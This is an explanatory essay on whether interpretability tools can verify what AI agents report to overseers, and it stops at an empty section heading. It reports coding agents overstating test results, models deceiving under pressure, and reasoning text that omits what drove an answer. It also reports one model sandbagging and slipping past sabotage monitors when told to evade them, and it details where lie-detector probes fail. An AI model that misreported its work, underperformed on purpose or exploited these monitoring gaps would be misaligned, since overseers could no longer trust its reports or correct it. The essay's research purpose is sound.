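# Can interpretability tools verify what AI systems report to their overseers?

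## Why would an overseer need a second source besides what an AI system says?

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a text one piece at a time. Further training turns it into an assistant. Many assistants now work as agents, which means that a developer connects the model to a file editor, a command line or a browser and leaves it to carry out a task over many steps. At the end, the agent writes an account of what it did. The overseer is whoever is responsible for checking the system, such as a developer's safety team, an outside auditor or a regulator. Overseers often read little besides the agent's account, because the full record of one job can run to hundreds of commands.

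Interpretability is the study of what a model computes between its input and its output. Researchers use its tools to read the numbers inside a model while it runs, and they hope that some of these tools can show whether the model's account is sincere and accurate, which would give the overseer a second source. Some other sources take less work to use, so it makes sense to use interpretability only where those are not enough.

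A coding agent that has repaired a program may report that it ran every test and all of them passed. Such reports are wrong often enough to matter. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and agents and compared each with the record of the work before it. In 162 of them (37.24%), they found at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support. The conversations come from early adopters who published their logs, and Yang and colleagues do not present the figure as a rate for coding agents in general.

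Agents' false reports usually exaggerate real work rather than invent it. Among 339 claims that agents retracted after a user challenged them, 69.3% overstated what real work had achieved, and only 3.8% misstated whether or when an action took place, or what it changed. In one case, the agent ran a code checker, kept only the output lines beginning with "Checked", and reported "All clean". The line it kept showed only that the check had run, and a later check found an error.

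*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents and includes tool-call logs for two of them, Claude Code and Codex CLI. These two ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps, but the study still confirmed 13 over-claims. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents had to build other agents. The record contradicted nine of their reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 reports that admitted partial success or failure. One of the nine came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which vouched for a final file that differed from every version it had run. An agent that says it ran the tests is therefore probably telling the truth, but an overseer needs to check its claim that all of them passed on the code it submitted.

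The problem does not seem to be fading as agents improve. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 16,118 episodes in 20,574 sessions in which a developer objected to something. Inaccurate self-reporting figured in 22.58% of these episodes, and its share grew between February 2025 and April 2026 even as the overall rate of problems fell. The data cover only complaints, so they leave out false reports that nobody noticed.

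### Four kinds of report

The test message is a report about the agent's own actions and their results. Agents also report on the world, their reasons and their internal states, and ordinary checks on these reports get weaker in roughly that order.

| Subject of the report | Example | Check without interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| The world | "The payment function rejects negative amounts." | Run the function, read the code, look up the fact |
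| Its own actions | "I ran every test and all passed." | Read the command log, rerun the tests on the same version |
| Its reasons | "I left out the login test because it was slow." | Rerun the task with a fast login test; a partial check |
| Its internal states | "I did not think this was an evaluation." | No direct check; only behaviour that fits or does not fit |

An overseer can check most of what an AI system says about its actions against a log. Yang and colleagues built a detector that has a language model, GPT-6 Astra, compare each claim in a report with the preceding record. It caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught 59.71% when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. The detector did not need access to the reporting agent's internals. It does need a complete record that refers to the right version of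 the code. The researchers had to leave 56 of 395 disputed claims unclassified because the records did not settle what state the work was in. Logs also help with omissions, which can leave a reader misinformed even when every sentence in the report is true. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) measures these by comparing how well the state of a task can be recovered from the report and from the execution record.

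An overseer can easily check a model's report about the world when they can find the answer independently. Checking is hard when the model has information the overseer lacks, for example about a subtle security flaw in code the model generated.

An overseer can test a model's stated reasons by experiment. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models for self-consistency, describes the procedure. The tester changes whatever part of the prompt the model's written reasoning named as decisive, runs the model again, and checks whether the answer changes as that reasoning implies it should. Suppose an agent says it skipped a login test because the test was slow. If it still skips the test when the test is fast, slowness was not the reason. If it now runs the test, the result fits the stated reason, but it also fits any other reason that predicts the same two results. The experiment tests a rule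 about the model's behaviour but doesn't show how the model arrived at that behaviour.

Logs don't record a model's internal states, such as its confidence, a suspicion that it is being tested, or an objective it has learned to conceal, even though these may all affect what it does.

### False, insincere and confabulated reports

Suppose two of the tests actually failed. The agent may have unintentionally filtered out the failure lines, so that the model internally represents the tests as passing. Its report is then false but sincere. The report is insincere if the failure lines were in view and the model represented the tests as failing but wrote that they passed. The model may also have written "all 412 tests passed in 38 seconds" because messages of this type tend to end that way, even though no run had produced those numbers and the model had no settled representation of the result. This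 is confabulation, a fluent, specific statement with no grounding in what it is supposed to describe.

An insincere report can be true. If a model mistook a passing test for a failing one and then wrote that it passed, rerunning the test would confirm the report but wouldn't show the overseer that the model was ready to mislead. A filtered log can be replaced with a better one, but a model that writes what it represents as false gives the overseer a reason to doubt its other reports too.

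A log or a rerun can show only whether the report is false. Showing that it is insincere requires evidence about what the model represents as true, and researchers have found ways to get some of this evidence from behaviour. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. In one setting, they asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 each multiple-choice question twice, once neutrally and once with a hint that the user meant harm, and kept the questions that it answered correctly the first time and wrongly the second. Ignorance cannot explain those wrong answers. The evidence of lying is weaker in another setting, where they trained a model to do mathematics well only when the prompt contains a password. They concede that such a model might hold no stable belief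 about the answer.

*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent the facts, such as an error message saying that a file does not exist, and has another language model judge whether the agent's report or conduct misrepresents them. Each of the 1,532 tasks has a neutral version and a version that adds pressure, a reward, a gap in supervision or a conflict of goals. Between the neutral and altered versions, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of deception rose from 2.20% to 36.80% on tasks with tools, and Claude Opus 5's rose from 20.37% to 64.35% on coding tasks. An error message in the prompt shows only that the model could have known the facts, since models do misread long inputs. The comparison between versions is better evidence of deception, because the facts are the same in both and a change such as an added deadline is unlikely to make a model several times less competent.

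Detecting confabulation requires another test, in which the tester changes what the system is describing and checks whether the description changes too. If an agent writes "all passed" just as often after runs in which the tester planted failures, its message does not depend on the results. A detector that looks for a conflict between what a system says and what it believes could easily miss this, because the system may have no contrary belief.

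### Why written reasoning does not settle the matter

Current reasoning models write out a chain of thought, a working text that comes before the answer, and this is often a good second source. An overseer who reads "two failures, but the user wants this finished, so I will report a pass" in the chain of thought needs no other tool to know that the reported pass is false.

But the chain of thought is also output, generated word by word through the same process as the report, and nothing forces it to include everything that influenced the answer. In the standard experiment, researchers add a hint towards one answer to the prompt, select the cases where the model follows the hint, and check whether its reasoning mentions it. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time, a result that *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites along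 with much similar evidence. Models can also keep producing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer, as Boppana and colleagues found in work that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites.

The same review also notes contrary evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model can follow a hint without working anything out, so it is not very surprising when the written reasoning leaves the hint out. A model planning to sabotage a large program over fifty steps might well have to write the plan down. Writing "passed" in place of "failed", as in our test message, needs no reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the chain of thought could find no sign of it. Even accurate reasoning text can be too incomplete to help much. *Lie to Me* (2026) separates faithfulness from monitorability and describes findings that models can appear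 faithful and still be hard to monitor because they leave out key factors.

Developers have begun to report that this source is getting worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published with the model on 3 September, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol: it has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The system card calls the decrease "substantial", in a passage quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

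These results come largely from tests in which someone told the model to hide. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. It saw no sign of reasoning encoded in innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This offers some reassurance about elaborate plots but very little about false test results, which a model could report without much reasoning. OpenAI concludes that auditing techniques have to go beyond the chain of thought.

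Future AI systems may write out less of their reasoning for overseers to read. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were alarmed by OpenAI's use of looped transformers in Astra, an architecture that passes its internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. Several of them were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies could take the technique further until people could no longer understand the reasoning steps.

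### Training models to confess

Another approach is to make the report itself more honest. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that, on request, adds a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have satisfied, assesses whether the answer satisfied them, and notes any doubtful judgement calls. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and the score never affects the reward for the main answer. An agent that doctored a test would therefore keep any reward it got for doing so and get more for admitting it.

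Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why they expect this to work. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt passes 10% of the time, while a trick fools the grader 50% of the time, so the model maximises its reward by tricking the grader. A false confession might also fool its judge 50% of the time, but an honest one can point to the trick, which is easy to verify. As long as the judge accepts the honest confession more than half the time, honesty earns more reward. OpenAI tested this with a weak judge that could not count words reliably. The model learned to fool the judge by labelling sentences in its main answer with false word counts, but its confessions became more accurate, until it was admitting nearly every failure.

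Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's wording makes this a share of all cases, so the miss rate among actual violations must be higher. In most misses, the confession was false but sincere, in the terms used above, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised that it had made a mistake.

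The argument depends on misconduct being easy to show. A model can point to a test it doctored, but it can't show its motive in the same way. Results in the follow-up by Barak and colleagues hint at this problem. Training made confessions more forthcoming on most evaluations but worse on one for deliberate underperformance. The decline came mostly from borderline cases where the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying high scorers. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about and leave out what nobody thought to ask.

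Related training methods give mixed results. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) fine-tuned models on 770 examples of admitting factual errors. The models then also admitted hidden objectives when interrogated, which allowed near-perfect detection even when they had been told to keep the objectives secret. However, the experimenters had put those objectives in the models' instructions, which is an easier case than a goal that arose in training. Wang and colleagues raised the average rate of honest answers across their five settings from 27% to 52% by fine-tuning, and to 65% by adding prompts that encourage honesty. That improvement is useful but not enough for an overseer to base a decision on, because a confession is another report from the same model and someone still has to check whether it is true.

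### What there is to read inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, another step transforms each list separately, and the model adds the results of both steps to the existing lists. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a score for every possible next token, uses the scores to pick one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation.

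A model's activations might provide a second source. When an agent is about to write "passed", attention can carry forward the words "2 failed" from test output much earlier in the text. The activation at that point may then contain information about the failure, whichever word the agent writes.

A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that reads a single property from a model's activations. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. Researchers train it on labeled activations, such as those from true and false statements, and could then apply it to the token "passed". The method is about a decade old. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace it to studies that recovered grammatical categories and sentence length from a layer's activations, and they caution against concluding too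 much from finding information there, since a model can carry information that it never uses.

A probe finds only what its trainer thought to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder doesn't need a target chosen in advance. The autoencoder is a network that breaks an activation into a few features from a large learned dictionary. People or other models then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. An overseer might notice that a feature for failing tests is active while the agent reports success.

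Verbalizers are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. One type, the activation oracle, answers questions, so an overseer could ask what an activation contains about the test result. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, an article on Anthropic's work, describes another type, the natural language autoencoder, which pairs the describing model with a second model that has to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Verbalizers' output is far easier to read than a list of features, but the language model that writes it can also confabulate.

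An attribution graph shows which internal features contributed to a particular output, and by how much. It is better evidence of why the system produced the output than of whether the output is true. A graph for the word "passed", for example, might show that the largest contribution came from the test output, or from the user's earlier demand that the job be finished by noon.

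## When does a reading from inside a model count as independent evidence?

An agent reports that all its tests passed, and a probe flags the message as a lie. How far the overseer should trust the flag depends on how often the probe flags lies, how often it flags honest reports, and how common lies were to begin with. Bayes' rule combines these numbers. In odds form it is:

odds of a lie after the reading = odds before the reading × likelihood ratio

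The likelihood ratio is the chance of getting a given reading from a lie divided by the chance of getting it from an honest report. If the ratio is 1, the reading gives no evidence about whether the report is honest.

An imaginary detector catches 95% of lies and flags 1% of honest reports. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.01, or 95. A clear reading, meaning no flag, has a ratio of 0.05/0.99, or about 1/20.

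Suppose 1 report in 1,000 is a lie. Out of 100,000 reports, 100 are lies, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest reports, so a flagged report has only about a 9% chance of being a lie. An unflagged report is very likely to be honest, because only 5 of the 98,906 unflagged reports are lies.

| Reports that are lies | Lies the detector catches | Chance that a flagged report is a lie | Chance that a clear report is a lie |
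|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 9% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 95% | 91% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 30% | 77% | 7% |

The first two rows describe the same detector, so an overseer can't interpret a flag without an estimate of how often the system lies. Yang and colleagues found 37% of work reports unfaithful, but that figure can't serve as the estimate because it includes honest mistakes.

In the last row, the lies are of a kind the detector was never tested on, and its detection rate falls to 30%. If false alarms stay at 1%, a flag is still correct about three times in four, but a clear reading lowers the chance of a lie only from 10% to about 7%. Unfamiliar lies are therefore a bigger problem for an overseer who uses a detector mainly for reassurance than for one who uses it to decide what to investigate.

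Lie detectors can fail on unfamiliar lies. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that detectors based on activations or output probabilities performed much worse when training had built the lying into a model than when a prompt had asked for it. Some models also reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false, as Berger (2026) showed in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*. An agent that skipped the two failing tests could write "every test I ran passed", and a detector trained to recognise falsehoods might not flag it.

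### Errors that two sources share

A second tool can help a great deal with false alarms. If two tools each have a likelihood ratio of 95 and their errors are independent, an overseer can multiply the ratios, and flags from both raise the chance of a lie from 1 in 1,000 to about 90%. The errors are independent if a false alarm from one tool on an honest report doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely, and the same is true of misses on lies. Independent tools will still often agree, because both respond to whether the report is a lie.

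When the two tools' errors are not independent, the overseer has to work out the second ratio from only the reports that the first tool has already flagged. Suppose the second tool flags 95% of the lies among those reports, but also half of the honest ones. Its ratio is then 1.9 rather than 95, and the probability of a lie after both flags is only 15%. If it repeats the first tool's errors exactly, the probability stays at 9%. Shared errors also weaken clear readings. When 1 report in 10 is a lie, two independent clear readings lower the chance of a lie to about 0.03%, but if both tools miss the same lies, it stays at 0.6%.

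Interpretability tools can share errors with the model they are supposed to check. In a natural language autoencoder, the network that writes the descriptions starts as a full copy of the model being studied. Its developers first train it on activations paired with Claude-written summaries of the preceding text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the copy inherits whatever vocabulary the original learned for describing itself. If a model has learned to describe its conduct as careful and honest, the copy may describe the model's activations that way out of the same habit, so their agreement would not be independent evidence that the description is true.

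Sources also share errors when they depend on the same text. An activation contains a lot of information about what the model has just read, and a verbalizer, being a language model, can guess much of the rest. A reading from inside a model can be independent evidence that the model is sincere without being independent evidence that its report is true. If an agent accidentally filters the failure lines out of a test log and then reports that the tests passed, a probe should correctly classify the report as sincere. An overseer would be wrong to treat that result as evidence about the tests, because the report and the probe reading both depend on the filtered log.

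A detector can also depend on the model's own statements through the labels used to train or score it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes on the Liars' Bench dataset. Its rule counts a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) infers what a model believes from answers that stay consistent across related questions. Both rules are sensible, but they rely on what the model says when it has no obvious reason to lie. If a model consistently misstates one of its beliefs, these rules record the misstatement as the belief and count a probe as wrong when it correctly disagrees.

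In Cooney's study, a detector and the labels used to test it clearly shared a source, the models' chains of thought. The study used 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs, and used their chains of thought to verify that they held those beliefs. The detector that reads the chain of thought held up best on these models. Cooney partly attributes this to the verification, which favoured beliefs readable in the chain of thought.

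Šekrst and Geld count a check on an explanation as independent only if it could refute the explanation and the tool's training could not have adapted to it. In their example, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An attribution graph suggested that the model first represented Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the graph had been wrong, the swap would probably not have produced that answer. The answer came from the model itself, but the features belong to a substitute network built to imitate it, so the check is not fully independent, as Šekrst and Geld note.

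### Translating what a model knows or predicting what people would think

Even with perfect labels, a tool can learn the wrong thing and still get every test question right. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, with an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these actions could replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, even though the footage shows no sign of it.

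The obvious remedy is to attach a second output, called a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on scenes simple enough to label with confidence and hope it will also answer honestly about scenes they can't follow.

Two different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the predicted footage. In every training scene the person is right, so the two reporters give identical answers and have identical loss, the error score that training reduces. Their answers differ only when the tampering would fool a person, in which case the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. If the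 people labelling the data make a mistake, the simulator gets a lower loss than the translator because it reproduces the mistake.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to fix this with harder examples, each of which catches some bad reporters, but none guarantees a translator. A trusted person could operate the vault, tamper with the camera in ways designed to fool other people, and then label the footage truthfully. This penalises a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of. AI assistants could teach the labellers more science, but the reporter could then simulate the better-informed labellers. It would still fail wherever the predictor had learned something that the assistants could not teach them with a similar amount of computation. People could also adopt the best predictive model that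 a computer search can find, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, in which case they could not label anything.

It is also hard to reward translation directly. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to favour reporters whose answers are hard to predict or vary with the predictor's internal state, on the theory that a reporter that does not use this state will fail the test. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the state as a random seed to pick one of the situations compatible with the footage, then answers as if that situation were the real one. Its answers vary with the predictor's state but do not reveal what the predictor represents.

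These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, and they say it is not obvious which reporter training would find. They also think it plausible at first sight that translation is the most natural solution, since the predictor already models the scene. So the arguments show that a tool could get a perfect score on questions people can answer and still be a human simulator, but not that existing tools are human simulators.

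A language model trained on human writing is likely to represent what people would say or believe, and a linear probe could read that representation even though the probe is much too simple to simulate a person itself. For example, a probe trained on logs that people had labelled could learn to detect whether a reviewer would conclude that the tests had passed, in which case it would fail on the same reports that fool reviewers.

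There is some evidence that probes confuse what is true with what someone believes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models adopt personas whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. They tested whether eight existing probes would flag the falsehoods or follow the persona's beliefs. Many of the probes failed, particularly at telling correct from incorrect answers given under the same persona. The beliefs here belong to a character rather than the overseer, so this is not quite the human simulator. But it shows that probes that looked like truth detectors on ordinary data were partly detecting something else.

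### When an internal signal deserves to be called a belief

A direct translator also works only if the model has a belief to translate. If the model has no belief about the tests, a probe will still produce a number, and an overseer may mistake that number for a belief. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) examined two early methods meant to read beliefs from activations and concluded that neither did.

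The first method, by Azaria and Mitchell, trains a probe on statements labelled true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt it for Meta's open model LLaMA 30b. After training on other subjects, probes that read the last layer classified 82.6% of scientific statements correctly. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 40.8%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 52.6%. The probes had apparently learned something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones.

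More negated sentences would probably fix this failure. Levinstein and Herrmann's deeper objection is that researchers can label only statements whose truth is clear, and among those statements truth nearly coincides with many other properties. A probe could do equally well by detecting whether a sentence is true and easy to verify online, true and commonly believed, or accepted by the scientific community. To rule out all of these alternatives, researchers would need statements they don't know how to label.

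The second method, contrast-consistent search, avoids labels. It gives a probe p pairs made up of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains it to minimise, on average over the pairs:

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term penalises the probe if the two probabilities don't add up to 1. The second stops it from answering 0.5 to everything. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, probes achieved very low loss but accuracies between 50% and 57% (50% is the minimum possible). They had mostly learned to recognise negation. One probe gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, although only about half of the affirmative sentences were true.

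This failure came from a particular setup, and disguising the grammar better might well prevent it. But coherence alone can't distinguish truth from other properties. For any property, the probability that a sentence is true and has the property, plus the probability that it is false or lacks the property, is 1. A probe for "true and commonly believed" is therefore just as coherent as a probe for "true".

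Even an accurate probe may not be reading a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle gives stock tips that are always wrong. The forecaster makes accurate predictions by reversing every tip. These predictions depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not his views, and he goes on buying stocks according to his own. Similarly, a probe can extract accurate information from a model's activations even if the model never uses that information as a belief.

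Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, turned these objections into four requirements, each of which a signal can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy requires the decoded signal to be mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. Coherence requires it to be consistent with logic and meaning, including for combinations of statements. For example, it should be the same for "every test passed" and "no test failed" when both describe the same set of completed tests. Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects, such as test results and the locations of cities. Use requires the model to rely on the signal as one relies on a belief when producing its output.

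Uniformity matters to an overseer because the purpose of the probe is to answer questions whose answers nobody has checked. Herrmann and Levinstein cite mildly discouraging evidence from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the pattern of activations separating true from false differed even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. But they expect better tools to help, because a signal that moves predictably between layers could still count as uniform if researchers knew where to look for it.

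A signal inside a model is evidence of insincerity only if the model uses it. If a model carries a trace of "2 failed" from its input but nothing it does depends on that trace, flagging the trace shows only that the information was present, not that the model wrote against its own belief. Researchers can test use by editing the signal and observing what changes. This is fairly easy with grammar, since a model whose representation of "people" has been edited to singular should be more likely to write "is" than "are". It is harder with belief, because the right behaviour depends on what the model is trying to do. A truthful agent could use the belief that two tests failed to write "failed", while a deceptive one could use the same belief to write "passed". An overseer would need to find other behaviour that depends on the belief, such as whether the agent goes back to repair the failing code.

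Bender and colleagues, and separately Shanahan, have argued that a system which only predicts the next word has no notion of truth, and so has nothing that deserves to be called a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans still track the truth about many things because it helps. In the same way, representing what is true may help a model predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the related claim that memorisation and shallow shortcuts fully explain what language models do. These replies seem right, but they show only that a model could have beliefs, and an overseer also needs to know that a particular probe has found one.

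Another approach infers a model's beliefs from its behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether attributing beliefs to a model lets an observer predict what it will do in new circumstances. It uses three settings: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Probabilities that the models state in words are relatively good measures of belief, especially for highly capable models. This weakens one of Herrmann and Levinstein's reasons for looking inside models, which was that language models did too little to reveal stable beliefs. Agents now act over many steps, so there is more behaviour to study than in 2024. But a stated probability is still a statement by the model, so it can't settle whether the model's other statements are sincere.

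The four requirements also transfer poorly to some internal states that a model might report. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies them to representations of emotion. It finds that the evidence is strongest for use and partial for coherence, and that uniformity has not been established. Accuracy has no direct analogue, because an emotion is not true or false. Researchers working on a probe for belief can at least start from statements they know to be true or false, but they have no comparable set of correct answers for an agent's report that it felt no pressure to finish.

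### Scoring a tool where nobody knows the answer

To measure how often a detector errs, someone must already know which reports are lies. Overseers want to use the detector on reports where they don't know this, so any error rate they use was measured on different cases.

The difficulty is worse for sincerity than for truth, because a researcher can look up whether Paris is in France but not whether a model believes it. Researchers can try to create the ground truth by training a model to have a known secret or a false belief. However, a model trained to state falsehoods may come to represent them as true, or may have no settled belief. According to a post on *Did you lie?*, most existing models trained for such tests do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say.

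Another response is to treat a tool's output as a hypothesis and verify it by other means, as the developers of natural language autoencoders recommend. Šekrst and Geld object that this advice works best where overseers need it least. Researchers can check a hypothesis about ordinary behaviour by intervening on the model or inspecting its training data, but there may be no second method that could settle whether a model released by a company has a concealed objective. This is somewhat too pessimistic, since a correct hint can lead investigators to evidence they would not have looked for, such as the faulty training data behind an early Claude model's unexpected replies in Russian. The objection is still serious if the overseer finds no such evidence and has to decide from the tool's reading alone.

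Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, give the most explicit defence of testing tools on questions that people can already answer. They tested whether three kinds of tool that read activations would help an AI agent predict how editing a prompt changes a model's behaviour, and found no improvement over reading the transcript alone. A tool that passed this test would have no direct use, because anyone with access to the model could make the edit and see the result. They argue in an appendix that this is largely unavoidable, because people can answer any question with a known answer without the tool. The sensible course is to build a proxy, meaning a test with known answers whose questions have the same form as the real ones. In this case, both the proxy questions and the real ones ask why a model behaved unexpectedly. Success on the proxy may indicate a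 more reliable tool, and failure is "a bad sign for the harder cases".

The argument from failure is partly convincing. Karvonen and colleagues kept only cases with a coherent cause, no obvious confounding change and a reproducible effect, and real investigations will rarely be so tidy. If a tool adds nothing under these conditions, there is little reason to trust it under worse ones. But the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how high a score was possible. Some effects may be unpredictable until someone runs the experiment, in which case the failure is partly due to the test.

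The argument also assumes that the real cases are harder in the same way as the proxy, but Karvonen and colleagues' explanation of their result gives a reason to doubt this. The same kinds of tool had helped investigators find behaviours planted by narrow training. A planted secret often shows up in activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an investigator only has to look for the concept that doesn't belong. In the natural cases, a feature of the prompt itself caused the behaviour, and the tools usually described both but almost never the connection between them. An unspoken suspicion of being tested could resemble either kind of case. It might stand out as a planted secret does if an overseer asks only whether it is present. Asking whether it caused the model to behave well is much closer to the questions on which the tools failed. The negative result should therefore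 lower confidence in answers about the suspicion's effect more than in answers about its presence.

Success on a proxy may not carry over to cases that people can't check, because the checkable cases in the proxy may share features that a tool can exploit. Levinstein and Herrmann raised the same problem about truth. Karvonen and colleagues' main caveat is that the proxy is only as good as the overlap between what edits to a prompt can test and what people use the tools for. They are hopeful because many of their edits bear on how a model internally represents its input, for instance how it interprets an ambiguous sentence. It is reasonable to expect some overlap for that reason, but this gives an overseer no way to measure how much.

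Suppose the imaginary detector catches 95% of lies on the proxy and 1 report in 10 is a lie. If the overseer were certain that the 95% carried over to real reports, a clear reading would leave a 0.6% chance of a lie. If the overseer thinks detection is equally likely to stay at 95% or fall to 30%, the chance is 4%. If further tests on different kinds of lie made the overseer 90% confident that the score carries over, the chance would still be about 1.3%. Testing the detector on another thousand lies of the original kind would make the 95% more precise but would hardly change the 4% or the 1.3%.

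## Can detectors trained on a model's activations tell when it lies?

Most lie detectors that read activations are linear probes, and many follow a recipe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, used the same recipe and describe most of its steps:

1. Collect about 200 simple facts, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". Feed each one to the model as its own reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
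2. Choose a layer and record the activation for every token of the reply except the last five.
3. Find weights that separate the two sets of activations. If h is an activation and w is the list of weights, the score is the weighted sum plus a constant b, written s = w·h + b. Training adjusts w and b so that 1/(1 + e^(−s)) comes as close as possible to 1 after the deceptive instruction and to 0 after the honest one.
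4. Score a new reply by averaging w·h + b over its tokens.
5. Run the probe on ordinary replies to routine requests, and set the threshold so that it flags 1% of them.

The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation extends in that direction. Some researchers compute w without training, by subtracting the average honest activation from the average dishonest one.

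Both versions of a fact contain the same words. The last five tokens are removed, so the probe might be given "The blue whale is the" without the end of the sentence, and it can't learn to recognise falsehoods. It can learn only what the instruction changed, which Natarajan and colleagues take to be the intent to deceive. But an instruction to play a deceptive person could also change the tone the model is preparing to use, or whether it treats the exchange as fiction. The training doesn't determine which of these differences the probe uses.

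### Looking for truth without labels

Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search in 2022, hoping to find a direction for truth without any labels. The method looks for a probe that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can meet this requirement perfectly and with complete confidence, even if the property has nothing to do with truth. The probe gives the "yes" answer a probability of 1 and the "no" answer 0 when a question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't.

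They then showed that this happens in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The label-free methods did no better than chance at classifying the reviews, and many of the probes separated Banana from Shed perfectly. In another test, they stated in the prompt whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

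These prompts were rather heavy-handed. One said that everyone copies Alice's answers, and for a model trained to follow instructions, the result was as clear only when Alice expressed her view even more emphatically. But contrast-consistent search also made much the same predictions as principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction along which data vary most. This suggests that contrast-consistent search was finding whatever was most prominent in the activations, whether or not that was truth.

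Labels solve part of this problem. If "Banana" appears equally often in honest and dishonest examples, detecting it doesn't help a probe trained on labels tell the two groups apart. But the probe can still use any property that differs between them.

### How well the probes transfer

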